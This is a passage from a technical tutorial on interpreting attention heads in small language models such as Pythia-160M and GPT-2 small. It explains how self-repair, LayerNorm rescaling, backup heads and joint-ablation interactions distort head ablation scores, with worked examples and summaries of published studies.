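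The same design gave a much weaker result in Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Averaged over layers, ablating six candidates caused a fall only 0.001 larger than ablating controls from the same layers. In the layer that best predicted the ratings, the fall was no larger than with the controls. Rivière and Trott suggest that heads in the larger model overlap in function.

Rivière and Trott's altered sentences are perhaps their most useful evidence for judging a flagged head. In the original sentences, the disambiguating word always came directly before the ambiguous one. When they inserted a neutral phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb", L2H1 attended mainly to "of", so it had mostly been attending to the previous word. L2H0 continued to attend to "friendly". When a verb supplied the context, as in "swung the bat", other heads attended to it instead. They had no human ratings for the altered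 sentences, so they could compare attention but not the effect of ablation.

New sentences of the original kind would not have revealed what L2H1 was doing, because the useful word would again have come right before the target. Held-out prompts from one template have the same problem. If every copying prompt repeats a list after four words, a head that attends a fixed distance back can look like one that finds matching words. The held-out data for the layer 3 head in Pythia-160M should therefore include lists of different lengths, with unrelated text between each list and its repetition.

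Rivière and Trott also examined nine versions of Pythia-14M that differ in their random starting weights. All of them learned the task at about the same stage of training. The head that attended most strongly to the disambiguating word was in the third layer in about half of them and in the fourth layer in the rest. A head's layer can therefore vary by chance even when the architecture and training data are the same.

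## How other components mask or inflate a head's score

A head's ablation score measures how the whole model responds to losing the head, even when held-out prompts and matched controls show that the score is unusual. Later heads and MLPs receive a changed residual stream, so their outputs change too, which can offset part of the damage or add to it. Two heads that contribute equally in the intact model can therefore have very different ablation scores.

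### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

The model computes its logits from the residual stream at the last position, after dividing the stream by a scaling factor $S$. Since the stream is a sum of writes, each logit is also a sum, as long as $S$ stays fixed:

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{1}{S}\sum_c w_t \cdot \text{write}_c + b_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the output matrix's vector for token $t$, and $b_t$ is a constant. A head's term in this sum is its direct effect on the token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures direct effects this way, after subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary so that a uniform shift in all the logits does not count.

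An ablation measures a component's total effect, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes from its direct effect. To measure the total effect, the experimenter replaces the component's output and lets everything after it recompute. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter makes the same replacement but holds all later components at their intact values.

Self-repair is the gap between the two. With both effects written as losses, so that a positive number means the component was helping, Rushing and Nanda's definition is

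$$\text{self-repair} = \text{loss of direct effect} - \text{total loss}$$

In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the correct token. Ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, so later components have made up the other 0.3. The other two rows below are invented examples of what else can happen.

| Head | Loss of direct effect | Total loss | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
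| Late head, partly compensated | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Late head, overcompensated | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Early head that works through later heads | 0.02 | 0.40 | −0.38 |

What a head writes at an earlier position has no direct effect on the prediction, because only a later attention head can carry it to the last position. If the layer 3 head in Pythia-160M is a previous-token head, it writes the useful information at "sat", but the model makes its prediction at the second "cat". The head's direct effect would then be almost useless for measuring its role in copying.

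An experimenter can also find out where the gap comes from. Any change in a logit has to arrive through some component's direct effect or through the scaling factor, so

$$\text{self-repair} = \sum_{\text{later heads}} \Delta\text{DE} + \sum_{\text{later MLPs}} \Delta\text{DE} + \text{effect of the new } S$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in a component's direct effect after the ablation. Saving every component's output in the intact and ablated runs is enough to compute all three terms.

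### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found self-repair in the IOI circuit, where backup name movers compensate for much of the loss when the regular name movers, the heads that copy the name to the output, are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured this again in 2026. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Someone judging by the ablation alone would attribute just 11% of the margin to the name movers.

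Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the self-repair in GPT-2. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which might lead the network to develop spare capacity. But McGrath and colleagues found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still have encouraged it in GPT-2.

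Researchers ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking for the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced each layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts in turn, and tracked the logit of the model's top answer. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

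In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers barely changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. They also found that some late MLPs normally lower the logit of the top answer, but lower it less when an attention layer promoting that answer is ablated.

At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response of later layers tracked the size of the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where that size explained 92% of the variance in the response. Nearly all of that response came from MLPs. Ablations in early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. The study removed whole layers and used one kind of prompt, so it did not show how much a single head's score is distorted on ordinary text.

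### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads in seven models, including Pythia-160M, GPT-2 small and Llama-7B. For the Pythia models, they used a million tokens from the Pile, the dataset those models were trained on. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and examined the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still did some damage, but the amount of repair varied enormously from token to token. In Pythia-410M, L22H11 and L20H6 were self-repaired on average, yet on individual tokens the compensation ranged from far less than the head had contributed to more than it had contributed. L20H14 in the same model had large direct effects on some tokens, but these had no clear relation to the effects of ablating it. No fixed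 correction, such as dividing every late head's score by 0.3, would recover the direct effects.

Rushing and Nanda think the noise from self-repair is less of a problem for circuit discovery than it might seem. Finding a circuit requires separating important heads from unimportant ones, and a few heads usually matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after losing part of their score. The ranking of borderline heads is less reliable, because it can change when self-repair affects them by different amounts.

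### Rescaling by LayerNorm

LayerNorm produces part of the compensation without any later head or MLP. It divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing that output tends to shorten the stream. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains.

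For a head whose write goes straight to the output, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. A 2% change in scale has hidden nearly two-fifths of the head's contribution.

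Pythia-160M is convenient for checking the effect of the final rescaling. Its heads and MLPs run in parallel, so nothing else follows a head in layer 11, the last layer. Among the tokens where L11H2 had its largest direct effects, resample ablation reduced the scaling factor on 91%, mean ablation on 99% and zero ablation on 100%. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit, which would give the head a negative ablation score on those tokens even though its direct effect was positive.

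A larger scale widens the differences between logits, which raises the probability of tokens with high logits and lowers it for tokens with low ones. So the compensation should be strongest on prompts the model already gets right. On random tokens, which Pythia-160M copies badly, rescaling could make an ablation look worse.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is very rough. They capped each token's restored share between 0% and 100% because the uncapped averages reached thousands of percent, both positive and negative. Capping also makes noise look like repair. If half the tokens were at −500% and half at +500%, the capped average would be 50% instead of 0%.

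In the IOI circuit, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effects when *Conditional Co-Ablation* held the scaling factors at their intact values, so most of that growth does not come from rescaling. The same check is easy to run on a flagged head. If the head's score changes greatly when the factors are frozen, much of the score's size comes from rescaling.

### Components that stop erasing a signal

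Some later components partly cancel what earlier ones write. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that subtracts $0.7x$ in response, leaving a net $0.3x$. Ablating the earlier component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, although the component's direct effect was $x$. The other $0.7x$ counts as self-repair, and they call this kind of self-repair anti-erasure.

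One study ablated head L10H11 in Pythia-160M and examined the neurons of the last MLP on the tokens where that MLP compensated most. On many of these tokens, the neuron that compensated most had been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation. A few such neurons could account for most of the MLP's compensation on a given token, but they varied from token to token, and no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed a little in both directions, and those changes largely cancelled out.

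Attention heads can also mask the effect of ablating other heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied L10H7 in GPT-2 small, a negative name mover in the IOI circuit. This head attends to an earlier word that the model is about to predict and lowers that word's logit. When the name movers are ablated, the model predicts the correct name less strongly, so L10H7 suppresses it less, which offsets part of the ablation's effect. The paper attributes 39% of the self-repair in one setting to this kind of suppression.

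L10H7 also behaves this way outside sentences about two people. In a sample from the 5% of completions in ordinary web text where the head affected the model most, 80% showed the same behavior. A head that makes the right answer less likely on a test can therefore serve a regular function in other text.

### What happens to a head in layer 3

Most of this evidence concerns late heads, but layer 3 is early, the fourth of Pythia-160M's 12 layers. Rushing and Nanda label the early part of their plot "Early-Layer Breakage". For heads in that part, the total loss tends to exceed the loss of direct effect, as in the last row of the table above, because later components contribute less after the ablation.

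"Breakage" covers two different situations. If an induction head loses the information it needs from a previous-token head, it will stop finding the match and contribute less, which is evidence that the previous-token head belongs to the circuit. Later components can also contribute less because the replacement put the residual stream into a state that never occurred in training. Both situations produce negative self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda did not try to separate them.

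Choosing the tokens where a head has its largest direct effect also works poorly for early heads. For a layer 3 head, those are the tokens where its output happens to promote the next word, which may have little to do with its main function.

They mention in an appendix that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired, perhaps because every prompt needs them. If so, the score of a layer 3 previous-token head would be fairly trustworthy. But the remark is anecdotal, and it fits poorly with L4H11 in GPT-2 small, which feeds the induction heads strongly yet barely affects copying when ablated alone. One possible explanation is redundancy. If several heads write the same information about the preceding token, the induction head can still find its match without any later component compensating. Direct-effect measurements do not detect this redundancy, so the experimenter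 has to remove several heads together.

### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Researchers disagree about what a compensating component was doing before the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes backups as dormant until a primary head fails. On this view, measurements in the intact model can miss them, because a fully dormant backup looks the same as a head that does nothing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating components already respond to the signal in the intact model, mostly by opposing it, and that their opposition shrinks when ablation removes the signal.

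A toy model from McGrath and colleagues shows why ordinary ablation cannot distinguish these accounts. Let $x$ be an upstream signal that normally equals $u$, and let the output be $y = x + f$, where $f$ is the response of a later component. With erasure, $f = -x$, so the output is always 0. With a switched backup, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise, so the output is $u$ both when $x = u$ and when $x = 0$. Setting $x$ to 0 therefore leaves the output unchanged in both cases. The experimenter has to try intermediate values of $x$ and check whether $f$ changes gradually or jumps.

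#### The dose scale

Ahmad and colleagues put every replacement value on one scale. They pair each prompt with a counterfactual partner that has the opposite answer, and record the activation of an important upstream unit (the "core") on both. Let $a$ be the activation on the prompt itself and $a'$ the activation on its partner. For a replacement value $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

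A dose of 1 leaves the activation alone, 0 puts it at the midpoint between the two answers, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose the clean activation is 4 and the counterfactual is 2. Then $m = 3$ and $\Delta = -2$, which gives:

| Replacement value | Dose | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Intact |
| 3 | 0 | No information about which answer is right |
| 2 | −1 | Full reversal |
| 0 | −3 | Far beyond full reversal |

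Zero ablation here does more than remove the signal, because it pushes the activation past the wrong answer's value by the full distance between the two answers' values. It has the opposite effect on the partner prompt, where the clean activation is 2 and the counterfactual is 4. There, zero has a dose of +3, which exaggerates the signal for the right answer.

Mean ablation does better on average if the dataset contains equal numbers of both answers, but it can still fail on individual prompts when the two activations are close together. For example, with activations of 3.1 and 2.9 and a dataset mean of 2.5, the dose is −5. Ahmad and colleagues observed mean-ablation doses with magnitudes up to 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of similar prompts changes little if the donor prompt has the same answer, and comes close to a full swap if it has the opposite one. Differences in dose could therefore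 explain some of the token-to-token noise that Rushing and Nanda found.

#### A fixed gain

To measure what a later unit contributes, Ahmad and colleagues hold the core at a chosen dose, replace the later unit's activation with its value on the partner prompt, and record how far the margin for the right answer falls. (In the partner run, the core sits at the mirror-image dose.) They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

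$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The intercept, *own*, is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about the answer. The gain, $\gamma$, is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative gain is a counterweight, and one with a positive gain is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B has an intercept of about −0.22 and a gain of −0.73. In the intact model it contributes −0.22 − 0.73 = −0.95, so it works against the right answer. It contributes −0.22 at a dose of 0 and +0.51 at full reversal. The neuron responds at the same rate throughout, but someone who saw only the intact model and the full reversal would conclude that a backup had switched on.

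They tested this on true-or-false judgments in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, the core was one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the effect. The later units were mostly neurons, along with single directions in the output of a head or MLP, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Of 81 such directions the core could reach, 68 passed the test, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays.

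A direction passed if its slope differed reliably from zero, regardless of how well a straight line fitted the points, so passing alone doesn't show that the response was linear. Ahmad and colleagues tested linearity separately by measuring responses at doses of ½ and −½ after fixing the fits. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at those doses, depending on the model. As they acknowledge, a curve through the same points predicted the responses even better, so the results support a smooth, roughly linear response more than an exact linear law.

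These results count against a switch that flips at the same dose on every prompt. But a switch whose threshold varied between prompts could still look gradual, because each point is an average over hundreds of pairs.

#### The test on the IOI circuit

In a test closer to the usual circuit work, Ahmad and colleagues used L9H6 and L9H9, two of the name movers in GPT-2 small, as the core. Ten heads of the published circuit lie in later layers, where the core can affect them. This time the test for the law included a check for curvature. Seven of the ten heads followed the law, all with negative gains. They were five backup name movers, the remaining regular name mover L10H0, and the suppression head L10H7.

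L10H7 has the largest gain in magnitude, at −0.89, which is seven times the next largest and nearly three times the gains of the five backups added together. Two other backups barely responded. The other negative name mover, L11H10, had a curved response, which became almost straight once Ahmad and colleagues included L10H7 in the core. L11H10 had apparently been receiving much of the core's signal through L10H7.

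A head with a negative gain can still help the answer in the intact model. If the intercept is large enough, the head can help at every dose, but less when the core's signal is strong. This seems to fit the IOI backups, whose combined direct effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation* was +0.57 before any ablation. As a group, they were already helping the correct name. "Counterweight" describes L10H7 well, but for the backups it may mean only that their contribution grows as the core's shrinks.

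*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports direct effects after removing all three name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues report total effects as they vary the signal in two of them. Their dose experiments are good evidence that compensation can be gradual and can start from a response already present in the intact model, but weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way. The response is linear only between doses of 1 and −1, and it levels off beyond full reversal. The main experiments cover one task at one answer position, with directions chosen for their readable vocabulary, and the IOI test adds ten heads in one model. No one has run the same experiments on a Pythia model or a copying task.

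### Low, high and negative scores

For the flagged head, the practical question is which of these effects could have produced its score.

A low ablation score is weak evidence that a head is outside the circuit. A late head can have a large direct effect on the output but a low score, because later components make up for most of the loss when it is ablated. You can detect this by measuring the direct effect. That measurement won't help with an early head that shares its work with other heads. The layer 3 head, for example, could have scored near zero and still been one of several previous-token heads feeding the same induction heads.

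A high score may come from an abnormal replacement value. The dose scale suggests a check, although the layer 3 head writes a whole vector and the scale needs a single number. The experimenter can pair each copying prompt with one that differs only in the word the head is supposed to pass on, such as "dog" in place of "cat" before "sat". Treating the head's outputs at "sat" as vectors, a natural extension of the formula is

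$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2\,(m - v)\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

This gives the dose along the line between the two outputs. $v$ may also lie off that line, so its distance from the line is worth recording too. If the zero or mean value often falls far outside the range from −1 to 1, replacing the output with the midpoint of the pair is a gentler test, because it removes only what distinguishes "cat" from "dog". If the score stays high at the midpoint, that is much better evidence that later components use this information. If it collapses, that suggests the original ablation had its effect some other way, or the head passes on something other than the word that changed.

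A negative score may mark a head that lowers the correct token's logit, as L10H7 does. For a late head, the obvious check is the sign of its direct effect. A negative direct effect means the head was lowering that logit. If the direct effect is positive, rescaling or overcompensation probably produced the negative score. A layer 3 head could get a negative score with hardly any direct effect, by supplying information to a later head that suppresses the answer. Removing the layer 3 head would then improve the model's copying, even though the head was part of the mechanism that regulates copying.

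## Ablating the flagged head together with established heads

To find heads that can stand in for each other, the experimenter removes the layer 3 head and an established head together and compares the damage with that from removing each alone.

### The interaction between two heads

Let $D(A)$ be the fall in the task measure when head $A$ is ablated, and $D(A,B)$ the fall when both $A$ and $B$ are. The interaction is the joint damage minus the sum of the separate damages:

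$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

| Relation | $D(A)$ | $D(B)$ | $D(A,B)$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Chain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Independent | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

Two previous-token heads that both supply an induction head with information about which token came before would be substitutes. Ablating either one does little damage, but ablating both leaves the induction head with nothing to match. A previous-token head and the only induction head that uses its output would form a chain. Ablating either one stops the copying, so ablating the other as well has no further effect on it. Independent heads contribute separately to the result, so the damage from ablating them together is the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone.

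The formula is symmetric in $A$ and $B$, so a negative interaction does not show which head feeds the other. If one does feed the other, it is the one in the earlier layer. But two heads can also work in parallel and both be necessary, for instance if one marks a position and the other supplies the word that a later head needs there.

Real chains are rarely as clean as the one in the table. If the layer 3 head helps copying only through the five listed induction heads, removing it should do no further damage once those five are gone. The joint damage then equals the damage from removing the induction heads alone, and the interaction is $-D(A)$, where $A$ is the layer 3 head. If that head scores 0.02 on its own, the interaction is −0.02, which is too small to distinguish from noise. A low-scoring head that might feed the induction heads therefore needs to be ablated with another head that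 might also feed them, instead of with the induction heads themselves.

Testing heads in pairs can also miss redundancy. Suppose any one of three previous-token heads is enough for copying. Removing one or two of them has no effect and removing all three has an effect of 1.0, so every pairwise interaction is zero. The experimenter finds the redundancy only by treating two of the heads as a group and testing the third against it. The formula works unchanged if $B$ is a group.

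### Running the test on the layer 3 head

1. Choose the partners. The five listed induction heads make one group. Other heads that attend mainly to the previous token are candidates for substitutes.
2. Compute the replacement values once, from the intact model, and use them in every run.
3. Run the same held-out prompts through the model four times: intact, without the flagged head $F$, without the partner group $P$, and without both. With $m$ for the average log-probability of the correct word, the interaction is $m_F + m_P - m_0 - m_{FP}$.
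4. Compute it for every prompt as well, and bootstrap over prompts. Heads that are substitutes on half the prompts and a chain on the other half can average out to zero.
5. Repeat the test with control partners.

For the last step, the experimenter can replace the induction heads with random heads from the same layers (two from layer 4, two from layer 5 and one from layer 8). Excluding the listed heads leaves 45 × 45 × 11 = 22,275 such groups, so a small p-value is possible again. These controls test whether the head interacts specifically with the induction heads. However, most random groups do little damage, and a group that does no damage is unlikely to form a chain with any head. Control groups that also match the induction heads in damage make a fairer comparison.

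### How a floor imitates a chain

The interaction depends on the scale of the outcome measure. Suppose a model chooses between two words and has a logit difference of 4 in favor of the correct one. Heads A and B each contribute 8 to that difference, and neither affects the other.

| Measure | Damage, A removed | Damage, B removed | Damage, both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 8 | 8 | 16 | 0 |
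| Probability of the correct word | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 | −0.95 |
| Log-probability, in nats | 4.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 | +4.0 |

The same two heads look independent, like a chain, or like substitutes, depending on the measure. Removing either head lowers the probability to 0.02, so removing the other can lower it by only another 0.02, which makes the heads look like a chain. Log-probability makes them look like substitutes instead, because it is almost flat near a probability of 1 and half of the first removal's effect occurs before it falls much. Log-probability should therefore not be the only measure for joint ablations, though it can be for single heads. If the sign of the interaction changes when the experimenter switches to the logit difference, the interaction is weak evidence about how the heads are connected.

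A task can also have a floor, since a model that has stopped copying cannot copy any less. The experimenter can find it by measuring the log-probability of the same words when the list has not appeared before. If the floor is 3 nats below the intact model's score, and ablating two heads together does the same 0.3 nats of damage as ablating either one alone, that is good evidence that the heads form a chain. If ablating each head alone already reaches the floor, the joint result is uninformative. In that case, moving each head's output only a quarter of the way to its replacement value keeps the damage small enough for the effect of a second ablation to show.

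### Conditional co-ablation

Testing pairs requires some idea of which head to pair with which. *Conditional Co-Ablation*, by Zhiren Gong and colleagues, instead removes a known set of heads $S$ and searches all the others for those that have become more important. The method, CoAx for short, goes as follows:

1. Run the intact model and save its logits and its probabilities $p$.
2. Ablate each candidate head $u$ alone, and record how every logit changes.
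3. Ablate the whole set $S$ at once and save the resulting logits as a second baseline.
4. Ablate $S$ and $u$ together, and record how the logits change from that second baseline.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

The size of a change $v$ is its variance over the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts:

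$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

A change that lowers every logit equally has size zero, as it should. Writing $v_u$ for the change in step 2 and $v_{u|S}$ for the change in step 4, the score is

$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(v_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(v_u)$$

The difference $v_{u|S} - v_u$ is exactly the interaction between $u$ and the group $S$, computed on every logit instead of on one task measure. It includes every higher-order term, so it would detect the third of three redundant heads if $S$ contained the other two. But the CoAx score compares sizes and ignores direction. A head that does more harm after the removal scores as high as one that helps more, so a high-scoring head still needs a check on the task.

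#### Why a dormant backup is invisible in the intact model

Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. Let $q$ be 1 while the set $S$ is present and 0 once it is gone. Let $b$ be the activation of a backup head, normally 1, and let $w$ be the change in the logits that produces the right answer:

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,b\,]\,w$$

With $q = 1$, the factor in front of $b$ is zero, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. Suppose a useless head also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula. It has the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as the backup, so any score computed from those three quantities gives both heads the same value. Ablating $S$ sets $q$ to 0, and the backup then supplies all of $w$ while the useless head still does nothing.

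The proof covers only those three quantities, measured one head at a time. It does not rule out other evidence from the intact model, such as what a head attends to or whether it is active together with the heads in $S$. It also applies to fully dormant backups, and the backups in the IOI circuit are not fully dormant.

#### Results on the IOI circuit

Removing the three name movers reduces GPT-2 small's margin of 2.57 by 0.28, and removing the eight documented backups reduces it by 0.30. Removing all eleven reduces it by 1.30, so the interaction between the two groups is +0.72, and they are clearly substitutes. About half of the margin remains, so other components must also contribute to the correct name's margin.

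Gong and colleagues gave CoAx the three name movers as $S$ and ranked the other 141 heads, finding the documented backups with an AUC of 0.941. Among scores based on gradients or single ablations in the intact model, the highest AUC was 0.665. Measuring the heads' effects only after removing $S$, without subtracting their original effects, gave 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Computing a gradient estimate in each state and taking the difference did nearly as well as CoAx, at 0.938.

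The ranking of 141 heads had an AUC of 0.941, but only four of the eight backups were in the top eight, and six were in the top twenty. A high rank is a reason to test a head further, but it doesn't establish that the head is a backup.

The labels also favor the method, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing any heads. It has five heads that attend to the correct name and could copy it but contribute little in the intact model. CoAx reached 0.983 on this list, and single ablation reached 0.444. However, some rankings based on the intact model also worked well on the original list. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by attention to the correct name gave 0.96.

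The most convincing control replaces the name movers in $S$ with other heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. The AUC with these sets averaged 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so disrupting the model to the same degree is not enough to reveal the backups. Some error in $S$ does little harm, since the AUC was still 0.92 with one irrelevant head added to the name movers, but it fell to 0.74 with four. Using a single name mover as $S$ still gave an AUC of 0.94.

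#### The freezing test

Removing the name movers may increase a backup head's effect, but that increase may not be what maintains performance on the task. Gong and colleagues tested this by removing the name movers and then holding a group of heads at their outputs from the intact model. The frozen heads still contribute what they normally do, but they cannot respond to the removal. If their response was restoring the margin, the margin should fall further when they are frozen.

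| Frozen group of eight heads | Further fall in margin | Documented backups in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.57 | 8 |
| Top eight by CoAx | 0.90 | 4 |
| Top eight by shared activity with the name movers | 1.97 | 3 |
| Top eight by the best intact-model gradient score | 1.36 | 0 |
| Random heads | 0.27 (± 0.37) | 0.25 on average |

The test confirms that the documented backups respond to the removal and that their response matters. But it is a poor way to choose between lists of heads, because ablating a group with no documented backups did more damage than ablating the backups. Many heads change after the removal, and the task depends on more of them than the eight labeled as backups.

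The damage from ablating one documented backup head also grew gradually. It averaged 0.046 with all the name movers present, then 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 as Gong and colleagues removed one, two and three of them. The damage from ablating random heads did not rise in this way.

Gong and colleagues then removed each method's top eight heads together with the name movers and compared the result with removing the documented backups. On a typical prompt, the margin differed from the target by 0.99 with CoAx's selection and by 1.24 with random heads. They call this a close match, but the 0.25 improvement over random heads is modest for a margin that started at 2.57.

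#### Other circuits and models

No list of known backup heads exists outside the IOI task, so Gong and colleagues froze heads one at a time in GPT-2 small and checked whether CoAx predicted which ones compensated for removed heads. They removed four sets of heads (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads) and tested each removal on three kinds of prompt. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12. For induction heads it averaged 0.19.

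In eight other models, they removed the four strongest induction heads along with the top ten heads from each ranking, and measured the damage to copying repeated random tokens. Removing the CoAx selection did more damage than removing ten random heads in all eight models. In Pythia-160M, it did 1.88 times as much damage as removing random heads, compared with 2.04 times for the ten heads with the highest ordinary ablation scores and 1.91 times for the next ten induction heads. Conditioning on the induction heads therefore brought no advantage in the model that matters here. More damage also may not mean a better selection, because the freezing test shows that heads outside the documented list can cause a lot of damage too.

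CoAx is still useful for the layer 3 head in two ways. When $S$ is the five induction heads, the layer 3 head's score should be negative if it feeds them, because ablating them removes part of its effect, and positive if it is a backup for them. When $S$ is the layer 3 head alone, the heads whose effects grow most are its candidate backups.

### Removing a whole community from Pythia-160M

Wang removed much larger groups of heads. Wang used only the weights to estimate which heads can read what others write, then divided the heads into communities with a clustering algorithm. In Pythia-160M, the community richest in induction heads has 25 members, including three of the five listed induction heads. Wang mean-ablated several sets of heads and measured how much of the induction gain on repeated random blocks each ablation removed.

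| Heads removed | Number | Gain destroyed | Loss, first block | Loss, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 24.55 | 7.33 |
| Induction heads in the community | 3 | 18.5% | not given | not given |
| All listed induction heads | 5 | 60.0% | 24.22 | 17.34 |
| Whole community | 25 | 86.2% | 24.46 | 22.10 |
| Community without its induction heads | 22 | 92.1% | 23.95 | 22.58 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 25 | 27.4% | not given | not given |
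| Random heads from any layer | 25 | 6.9% | not given | not given |

Removing all five induction heads eliminates 60.0% of the gain, so other components must contribute to copying. The two induction heads outside the community seem important, since removing only the other three eliminates 18.5%. Wang does not report the effect of removing those two alone, which would show whether the two groups are independent or substitute for each other. A loss of 41.5% would mean they are independent, and a much smaller loss would mean they are substitutes.

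Ablating random heads from the community's own layers destroyed four times as much of the gain as ablating random heads from any layer, which shows how much the layers matter. Part of this gap may be accidental, because Wang drew the controls from outside the community, where the other two induction heads are, and some control sets may have contained them.

#### Why removing more heads did less damage

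Removing 22 heads destroyed 92.1% of the gain, but removing the same 22 plus three induction heads destroyed only 86.2%. Part of the reason is that Wang measures the gain as the loss on the first block minus the loss on the repeat. Removing the three extra heads lowered the loss on the repeat by 0.48 nats, but it also raised the loss on the first block by 0.51. About half of the gap therefore comes from first-block tokens, which the model had no chance to copy.

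The other half is hard to interpret because the losses are so high. Guessing evenly among some 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8 nats, so a model with a loss of 22 is confidently wrong. A change of half a nat at that level may mean only that the model has become slightly less confident in its wrong answers. Induction heads cut off from their usual inputs may also attend to the wrong tokens and copy them, in which case ablating those heads would remove a source of error. Wang did not test this possibility or report how much the Pythia-160M figures vary between samples of random tokens. In GPT-2 small, the figures varied by at most 1.1 percentage points.

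Whatever the cause, the effect of removing the three induction heads depends on what else has been removed. Removing them from the intact model eliminates 18.5% of the gain, but removing them after the other 22 restores 5.9 points. A claim that a head is necessary for copying therefore has to specify which other components were working.

#### The previous-token head in GPT-2 small

The same experiment in GPT-2 small helps explain why removing the previous-token head L4H11 alone destroyed only 1.9% of the gain. Removing the 24 other community members that are not induction heads destroyed 13.5%, which is unremarkable because one of five random control sets destroyed 36.1%. But removing L4H11 along with them destroyed 72.9%, while no control set for that larger group destroyed more than 3.5%. The interaction between L4H11 and the other 24 heads is +57.5 points, which is strong evidence that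 the others can compensate for its removal.

Adding the five induction heads gives a less clear result. Ablating them alone destroyed 60.8% of the model's copying, and ablating the other 25 heads destroyed 72.9%, but ablating all 30 together destroyed 94.7%, an interaction of −39.0 points. At least 33.7 of those 39 points come from a floor effect, because the two separate figures add up to 133.7% and a model can hardly lose more than 100% of its copying, so the interaction is weak evidence for a chain, even though it looks like one. The sign also depends on the grouping. If L4H11, the 24 others and the induction heads are counted as three parts, their separate damage adds up to 76.2%, which is less than the joint damage. Wang reads that excess as redundancy, and the +57.5-point interaction supports this for L4H11 and its neighbors, but not for the induction heads.

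In GPT-2 medium, removing the five listed induction heads destroyed only 4.7% of the gain, while removing their whole community destroyed 93.4%. So established heads can be as easy to replace as any others, and a flagged head that scores higher than they do when each is ablated alone may have fewer substitutes.

MLP neurons, as well as other heads, may substitute for an ablated head. Wang also mean-ablated the 1,000 MLP neurons in Pythia-160M with the strongest connections into the induction heads. This removed 37.1% of the gain, compared with 5.1% for random neurons from the same layers. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.42 nats, so part of the effect is probably general damage.

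### Greedy search and averaged scores

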